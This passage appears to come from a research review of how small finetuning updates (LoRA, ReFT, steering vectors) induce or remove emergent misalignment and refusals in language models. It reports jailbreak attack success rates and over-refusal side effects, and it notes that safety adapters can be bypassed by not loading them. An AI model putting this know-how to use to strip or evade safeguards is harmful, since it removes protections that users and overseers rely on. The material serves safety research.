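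A fixed vector can also make a model less safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the resulting changes in its hidden representations. When they added this average to the original model as a steering vector, the model gave harmful replies in all 16 categories of requests tested. This kind of harm therefore doesn't require the steering strength to vary by token. Because the requests were themselves harmful, the experiment is better evidence of lost refusals than of harmful answers to harmless questions. The two effects don't always occur together. In models that had become emergently misaligned, Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, one of the two collections of harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used.

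### Misalignment at different ranks

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA at four ranks and collected 800 replies at each rank. Because the finetuned models often replied with code, the table also gives the misaligned share of coherent prose replies.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all replies (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose only (%) | Coherent replies (%) |
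|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 93 |

The smallest adapter produced the most misalignment and the least coherent text. Full finetuning of the instruction-following model on the same data gave a misalignment rate of 0.3 per cent, which stayed low across three learning rates and up to three passes over the data.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a harmful persona that the model can already represent and that happens to write bad code. Their measurements fit this explanation. The cosine similarity between the change finetuning made to the hidden representations and a direction associated with misaligned replies was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 under full finetuning.

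The trend may be specific to this model and dataset. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at about 2 per cent or less at every rank. Small differences in the table are also unreliable, since a separate comparison at rank 32 gave 3.4 per cent instead of 5.1.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found the opposite trend in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their training data included harmful medical advice as well as insecure code.

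| Model | Rank 4 (%) | Rank 16 (%) | Rank 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Average | 7 | 23 | 29 |

These adapters changed only the matrices that produce the attention queries and values, so the smallest ones may have learned too little from 1,000 examples. Nghiem and colleagues trained each combination of model, dataset and rank only once, but the rise from rank 4 to rank 16 appears in all four models.

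The training data can matter more than the size of the update. Full finetuning of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code caused almost no misalignment, but full finetuning on harmful medical advice produced a misalignment rate of about 22 per cent in Drake and Eberstadt's tests. Nghiem and colleagues found rates between 17 and 37 per cent after full finetuning on harmful financial and professional advice. A developer therefore can't prevent emergent misalignment just by choosing a smaller or larger adapter.

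### Removing and transferring the direction

Turner and Soligo's group found in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that finetuning on different narrow datasets moved the hidden representations in nearly the same direction, and that they could steer a model along this direction or remove the direction from it. Nadaf compared three of the group's published adapters, for medicine, finance and sports. After subtracting the effects they shared with finetuning in general, the similarity between their effects was 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters.

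Drake and Eberstadt found that deleting a model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 21 to 10 per cent. They also added one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.8 per cent of the second model's replies misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions, so the direction did transfer, but its effect in this test was small.

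Nadaf looked for such directions before any harmful finetuning. The original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. The differences between the hidden representations gave a small "persona subspace", which Nadaf then removed or added:

| Experiment | Misaligned replies (%) | Control with random directions |
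|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful finetuning | 27.7 | |
| Removing the subspace throughout finetuning | 0.0 | 27.5% |
| Adding the subspace to the original model, at increasing strength | 0.3 to 45.4 | No misalignment |

At least 98 per cent of the replies in the last experiment were coherent. Since nobody had finetuned that model on harmful data, the misbehaviour must have drawn on something it had already learned. This would explain why so few new parameters are enough, because the adapter only has to bring out a kind of behaviour rather than store it. Training 13 parameters may have improved a model's performance in mathematics for the same reason.

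Removing the subspace during finetuning reduced misalignment to zero, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have kept it from learning to act as any harmful character. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after finetuning, as the model wrote its replies, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. The subspace seems important for learning the behaviour, but the finetuned model can evidently produce it in other ways.

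Steering a model away from the direction can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this during full finetuning on harmful medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt think training may have overcompensated for the steering. A developer who knows the direction still has to test whether a particular way of suppressing it works.

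### The July 2026 challenge

Rao and colleagues asked whether emergent misalignment can be reversed and then brought back. They finetuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Other runs started and ended with safe advice. Each of the 6,000 questions in the dataset had a risky answer from Turner and colleagues' data and a safe one that the researchers generated with GPT-4o. They repeated the experiment with a rank-1 and a rank-32 LoRA and regularly tested the model on eight harmless questions, sampling 50 replies to each.

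Both adapters made the model misaligned in the first phase, which used risky advice. In the second phase, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment. A third phase of risky advice barely brought it back when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, but the model became misaligned again when the researchers matched the lengths.

This challenges claims that a little safe data can permanently repair a model, but it doesn't affect the original finding in the same way, because in the runs that began with risky advice, the model became misaligned before it had seen any of the long safe answers.

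Rao and colleagues also dispute a claim about how the adapter changes during training. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the direction that a rank-1 adapter learns, which they linked to the onset of misalignment. If $v_t$ is the adapter's vector at step $t$, the test for such a turn is

$$\cos(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t).$$

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and 1 if it reverses. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 in the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. In later phases the measure went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, though they add that this doesn't imply it is absent. They leave open whether emergent misalignment reflects a real change in the model's representations or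 is an artefact of finetuning.

Part of this comparison is hard to interpret because the spike comes from the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment graph is labelled as showing the rank-32 adapter. The later oscillations are better evidence that the measure can't serve as a general warning sign.

Nadaf, who was not involved in the earlier studies, replied that the difference in length comes from the safe answers made for the new experiment, not from the data behind the original findings. This is correct, and it limits what the length result can show. Nadaf also objected that the cosine measurements are correlational and lack a comparison with chance. The experiments that add or remove directions are stronger evidence for an internal cause because they include random controls. They do not show whether the turn reported by Turner and colleagues happens reliably.

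### From test models to deployed ones

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They finetuned each model on insecure and on secure code with rank-32 LoRA, using two random seeds, and counted emergent misalignment only if the insecure version was significantly worse. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. These results don't mean that small models are safe, because Nghiem and colleagues found high rates of misalignment in much smaller models finetuned on harmful advice.

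All these experiments used training data chosen because it was flawed, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary finetuning causes emergent misalignment. A control experiment by Nghiem and colleagues is more relevant to a developer with clean data. They trained four models on reckless stories about extreme sports and on safe stories written for the same prompts. Training on the reckless stories led to misalignment rates of 7 to 26 per cent. Training on the safe stories led to rates of zero in three models and 0.5 per cent in the fourth.

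A developer who can't check every example could stop training earlier. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. They chose these versions using the same alignment test whose results they report, so a new test might show more misalignment. They could not save earlier versions of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3 per cent of the original value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

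Testing the finished model takes more than one misalignment rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, and that a model with a low rate can still have changed a lot in one kind of behaviour. The usual tests also use short written answers, so they can't show what a misaligned model would do with tools or on a long task, which matters more for many deployed systems.

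## Adding safety behaviour with a small update

Researchers have used small LoRA and ReFT adapters to teach models to refuse many harmful requests they used to answer, in some cases with little loss of other abilities. They have measured less carefully how often these models refuse harmless requests. The protection lasts only while the adapter stays attached.

### The safety tax

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a developer takes a model already trained to reason and teaches it to refuse harmful questions. The experiments used full finetuning on s1.1-32B, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. Every answer in one dataset, DirectRefusal, is a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. The answers in the other dataset, sampled from SafeChain, reason at length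 first.

The table gives the average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, then the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, both in per cent.

| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After finetuning on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After finetuning on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

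Huang and colleagues named the loss of reasoning the safety tax. If $J(\theta)$ is a model's reasoning score and $\theta_0$ stands for its parameters before safety training, the definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) amounts to

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. Two other 32-billion-parameter models each lost about 15 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The name follows an older term, "alignment tax", for the abilities that models lose when developers train them on human preferences, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

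Reasoning models can be safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. The tax is the effect of one way of adding safety, as a separate stage at the end of training.

A lower score doesn't always mean that a model reasons worse. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think for one sentence and then decline. A model that does the same with math problems will score badly even if it could still solve them.

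### LoRA on reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal training on three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They compared five passes of full finetuning with ten passes of rank-1 LoRA applied only to the feedforward matrices. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies to two collections of harmful requests, and tested reasoning on competition mathematics, GPQA and programming.

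The scores appear only in plots, which show that the LoRA models were about as safe as the fully finetuned ones and reasoned almost as well as the original models. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on programming, and the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapting one of the three feedforward matrices in only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as adapting it in every layer.

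Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully finetuned models often refused to write code, so part of their lower programming score comes from refusing harmless tasks.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how many directions full finetuning had changed. They used the stable rank, which counts directions in proportion to their strength:

$$\text{stable rank}(\Delta W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

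where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the change. Singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.5, although the ordinary rank is 3. For the 14-billion model, the stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Since refusal seems to need only a few directions, they conjecture that the others interfere with reasoning.

The measurement confirms that full finetuning changes many directions, but it doesn't show that those changes caused the loss. The learning rate is another possible cause. The researchers used 0.00005 for both methods, while LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full finetuning, so full finetuning may have changed the model more than it had to. They tested the models after every pass, so the plots include less-trained versions, but a lower rate might still have given full finetuning a better result.

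Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory, based on a model that consists of a single matrix. It has learned one task and now trains on a second, which uses perpendicular input directions. Let $C$ be the old task's loss for a matrix of zeros, $D$ the stable rank of what the matrix learned for the old task, and $r_{\text{new}}$ the rank that the new task requires. If training runs until it converges, full finetuning forgets the old task completely. With LoRA at a sufficient rank $r$, the loss on the old task is at most about

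$$C\,\frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D}.$$

With $r = 8$ and $r_{\text{new}} = 1$, that is 7 per cent of $C$ when $D = 100$ and 70 per cent when $D = 10$. An ability is more likely to survive a few unnecessary changes if it is spread over many directions.

The result for full finetuning describes an endpoint that real training may never approach. In the theory, the new task's inputs contain faint noise along the old task's directions, and a fully finetuned model forgets the old task because it learns to ignore that noise. If the noise is a hundredth as strong as the signal, learning to ignore it takes roughly ten thousand times as many steps as learning the new task.

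If this theory is right, LoRA should do worse when the ability being preserved is simpler than reasoning. That happened with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where LoRA gave a poor tradeoff between safety and instruction following. But that model is also much smaller than the others, and different researchers have had good results with larger instruction-following models.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that models lose reasoning ability because other models or people wrote the refusals they learn from. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal answers in its own words, then ran full finetuning separately on the original and rewritten answers.

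| s1.1-7B | Reasoning (%) | Safe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Original refusals | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Refusals in the model's own words | 48.7 | 96.3 |

Every weight could change in both runs, so the freedom to change many directions can't by itself explain most of the tax. Rewriting gained a similar 21 points on a second dataset, but only 3 points on a third. It may also have lengthened the one-sentence thoughts, which would make the model less likely to skip its reasoning elsewhere. LoRA and rewritten data could both work by keeping the model's behaviour on other questions close to what it was.

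### Refusal training and preference optimization

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-following models. They trained them on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, using either supervised refusal training or DPO. For DPO, they paired each safe answer with a harmful one. Some full-finetuning runs also included 12,000 general examples. The table shows, in per cent, the attack success rate on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and accuracy on two tests of general ability.

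| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Refusals, full | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| Refusals and general data, full | 16.25 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 15.30 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Refusals, LoRA | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| DPO, full | 15.95 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 6.45 | 11.8 | 45.8 |
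| DPO, LoRA | 29.40 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 11.15 | 54.4 | 46.2 |

The Llama results for refusal training are the best evidence for LoRA here. LoRA blocked nearly as many attacks as full finetuning and lowered the MMLU score by about a point. The learning rates were also more suitable, because LoRA's was ten times that of full finetuning. Full finetuning still did damage at a fiftieth of the rate used in the reasoning experiments, so an excessive rate can't be the whole cause of the tax.

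On Qwen the comparison is less clear, because 7.8 per cent of attacks succeeded after LoRA and almost none after full finetuning. LoRA may have preserved some of the accuracy only because it trained the model less. The same applies to DPO, where LoRA did almost no damage but also improved safety less. LoRA did reduce accuracy on Mistral-7B, where refusal training with it lowered attack success from 56.7 to 7.2 per cent but also lowered the MMLU score by more than 3 points.

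Llama's MMLU score of 9.3 is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model can't simply have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues scored a reply as correct only if it began with the right option, so refusals counted as wrong. When they read samples, they found that the fully finetuned models often refused harmless instructions. The same Llama model still solved 66.3 per cent of HumanEval's programming problems, down from 68.6. Much of the apparent loss of ability therefore seems to be excessive refusal. The researchers give no rate of wrong refusals for any method, so it is unclear how far LoRA avoids the problem.

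### Does safety occupy its own subspace?

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA preserves other abilities because it puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one those abilities use. To measure this, they took the eight strongest right singular vectors (input directions) of each original matrix $W_0$ and of its change $\Delta W$. With these as the columns of $V_0$ and $V_\Delta$, they computed

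$$S = V_\Delta^{\top}V_0,$$

an eight-by-eight table of cosines, and recorded its largest entry. They then compared the five highest values in each model. These were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full finetuning.

A cosine below 0.1 is about what chance would produce. If all the directions were random, the largest of the thousands of cosines in this comparison would be about 0.06. LoRA starts with a random matrix $A$, and $BA$ responds only to input directions in the span of $A$'s rows, so the near-orthogonality may come from this random start regardless of what the model is learning. But the random start isn't the only cause, since adapters trained on finance and on code overlapped more with the original matrices and did more damage to general abilities.

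Low overlap with eight directions also doesn't prevent interference. Suppose $W_0$ is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, and the update responds only to the second coordinate. The update has zero overlap with the strongest direction, but $W_0$ also uses the second coordinate, so the update changes an output that the model depends on. A full-rank matrix responds to every input direction, so no nonzero update can be perpendicular to them all.

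Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea more directly on their 14-billion-parameter model. By their measures, LoRA's changes overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full finetuning's changes did. Penalizing overlap during training made little difference. Removing the overlapping part after training reduced safety, and they had to scale up the rest of the change to restore it. The resulting model did better than plain LoRA on mathematics and science, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other. If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, removing it should have helped more consistently.

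Mou and colleagues' measurements of hidden representations are more convincing. Refusal training with LoRA moved the last token's representation less than full finetuning did on harmless prompts, but more on jailbreak prompts. It also changed the weights more in most layers. LoRA's effect was therefore more concentrated on jailbreak prompts, which would explain the preserved abilities even if the weights overlap.

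### Command-V: moving a refusal edit between models

A representation edit can also add refusals, and it may work on a model other than the one it was trained on. In *Command-V*, Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 DiReFT edits on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The edits act on the last prompt token in every other layer. The researchers then transferred each model's edits to the other.

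The two models' representations have different lengths, 3,072 and 4,096 numbers. To translate between them, the researchers ran both models on 1,030 ordinary prompts and fitted matrices that predict one model's representation from the other's. They paired layers at the same relative depth. If $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the donor's edit makes to $h$, the recipient computes

$$h_R \leftarrow h_R + C_{D\to R}\,\Delta\big(C_{R\to D}\,h_R\big).$$

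$C_{R\to D}$ maps the recipient's representation $h_R$ into the donor's representation space, and $C_{D\to R}$ maps the resulting change back. Neither step requires further training by gradient descent. The edits are tiny, but the matrices for 14 pairs of layers have 353 million entries, more than 4 per cent of the larger model's parameter count.

The table shows the percentage of 2,000 harmful prompts for which the attack succeeded and the percentage of 221 harmless prompts that each model wrongly refused. The harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks, for example by describing a parallel world where everything is legal.

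| Recipient | Attack success: original | Trained edit | Transferred edit | Wrong refusals: original | Trained edit | Transferred edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 36.9 | 28.6 | 20.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3B | 31.3 | 12.2 | 16.4 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 14.5 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the transferred edit blocked more attacks than the edit trained directly on that model, but it doubled the number of wrong refusals, from 5 to 10. The transferred edit may simply have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the transferred edit blocked fewer attacks than the directly trained one and caused more wrong refusals. The model refused about one in seven harmless prompts.

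A translated edit doesn't have exactly the same effect as the original. The edit trained on the 8-billion-parameter model lowered attack success by 8 points on that model and, after translation, by 15 points on the smaller one. The translation matrices were fitted on only 1,030 prompts, so they can carry at most 1,030 independent directions. Some transfers in Wang and colleagues' other experiments produced incoherent text. Edits that suppress refusals also transferred, including between model families, where edits that add refusals worked less well.

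### SafeInt: making jailbreaks look like plain harmful requests

*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the developers of ReFT, studied why jailbreaks work. From about the tenth layer onwards, simple classifiers could distinguish the representations of jailbreak prompts from those of both harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. Safety-trained models refuse these plain harmful requests, so the researchers trained a single LoReFT edit to make the representations of jailbreak prompts resemble theirs.

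The edit acts on the last prompt token at layer 12. Training used 128 prompts of each kind and minimized

$$L = \alpha\sum_{\ell}\big(L_{\text{class}}^{(\ell)} + L_{\text{contrast}}^{(\ell)}\big) + \beta\,L_{\text{recon}}.$$

The sum covers chosen layers after the edit. $L_{\text{class}}$ is low when a classifier labels the edited representations of jailbreak prompts as plainly harmful, and $L_{\text{contrast}}$ pulls these representations towards those of plain harmful requests and away from those of harmless ones. $L_{\text{recon}}$ penalizes any change to the representations of plain harmful and harmless requests. LoReFT can move the jailbreak representations while preserving the others because, unlike a fixed steering vector, it can change each representation differently.

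The table shows attack success on Vicuna-7B for 50 harmful requests, so one reply accounts for 2 points.

| Form of the request | No defence (%) | SafeInt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 0 |
| GCG (adds an optimized string) | 90 | 0 |
| AutoDAN (optimized prompt) | 82 | 2 |
| DeepInception (fictional scene) | 64 | 0 |
| PAIR (another model writes the prompt) | 54 | 2 |
| TAP (another model writes the prompt) | 84 | 8 |
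| Translation into another language | 30 | 4 |

Training included only GCG prompts, so the protection extended to attacks not used in training. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack success rates of up to 34 per cent fell to zero. When the researchers optimized prompts for two of the attacks against the defended Vicuna, at most 6 per cent succeeded. These are good results, but the samples are small and both models date from 2023.

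The researchers report only chat quality, so we don't know how many more harmless requests the models refuse after the update. Vicuna's rating on MT-Bench, a test with 80 conversations, fell from 5.21 to 5.09 out of 10, and Llama's hardly changed. Without $L_{\text{recon}}$, Vicuna's rating dropped to 4.09, so the penalty helps preserve chat quality. But ordinary conversations don't test whether a model now refuses harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, which is the problem Wang and colleagues found with their edits.

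### Why small updates can both add and remove refusals

A low-rank update can change the few refusal directions in a way that weakens or strengthens refusal, depending on the training loss. These results are therefore compatible with those for ordinary finetuning, where a small update made for some other task can weaken refusals.

The two kinds of experiment also check for damage to different things. After safety training, researchers test reasoning and general knowledge, which probably depend on many directions and so lose little to a small update. After task training, they test refusal, which is much easier to disrupt. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's bound is similarly weaker for abilities that depend on few directions. If the ability to preserve has a stable rank of 100, the loss from seven unnecessary directions is at most 7 per cent of $C$. If it has a stable rank of 4, the number of refusal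 directions that *RefusalGuard* reports for one model, the bound exceeds $C$ and so provides no guarantee. This is only an analogy, since the theory concerns a single matrix.

Xie and colleagues found that ten examples could bring out effective refusals in a reasoning model. They suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' account of safety training as routing. But if ten examples can establish refusals, a similarly small amount of data may remove them. Mou and colleagues trained safety adapters in three successive rounds without losing earlier gains, but every round taught refusals. They don't report whether the gains would survive later finetuning on an unrelated task.

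### When the adapter can be left out

Removing a model's adapter also removes the safety it added. For Mistral-7B, leaving out the LoRA adapter would raise the attack success rate from 7.2 per cent back to 56.7 per cent.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it with and without the adapter, withdraw an adapter that makes the model refuse too much, and train another when new jailbreaks appear. In three rounds of training by Mou and colleagues, each adding five types of jailbreak, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3 per cent to 10.8, 5.8 and then 1.5, while the model's MMLU score stayed near 54. Customers can't detach the adapter because they have no access to the weights.

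The company could still leave out the safety update by mistake. This risk is especially high for ReFT edits because they need special software to run. The error would be hard to notice in normal use, because a good safety adapter barely changes the answers to harmless questions. The company should therefore test the deployed system with harmful requests, and repeat the test after every software change.

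Anyone who downloads the model and adapter as separate files can avoid the added refusals by not loading the adapter. This takes less effort than finetuning refusals away, since it needs no harmful examples or training. Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights prevents this, but that helps only if the original model is not public. All the models in these LoRA and ReFT experiments are available for download, so a user could still get the original without the added refusals.
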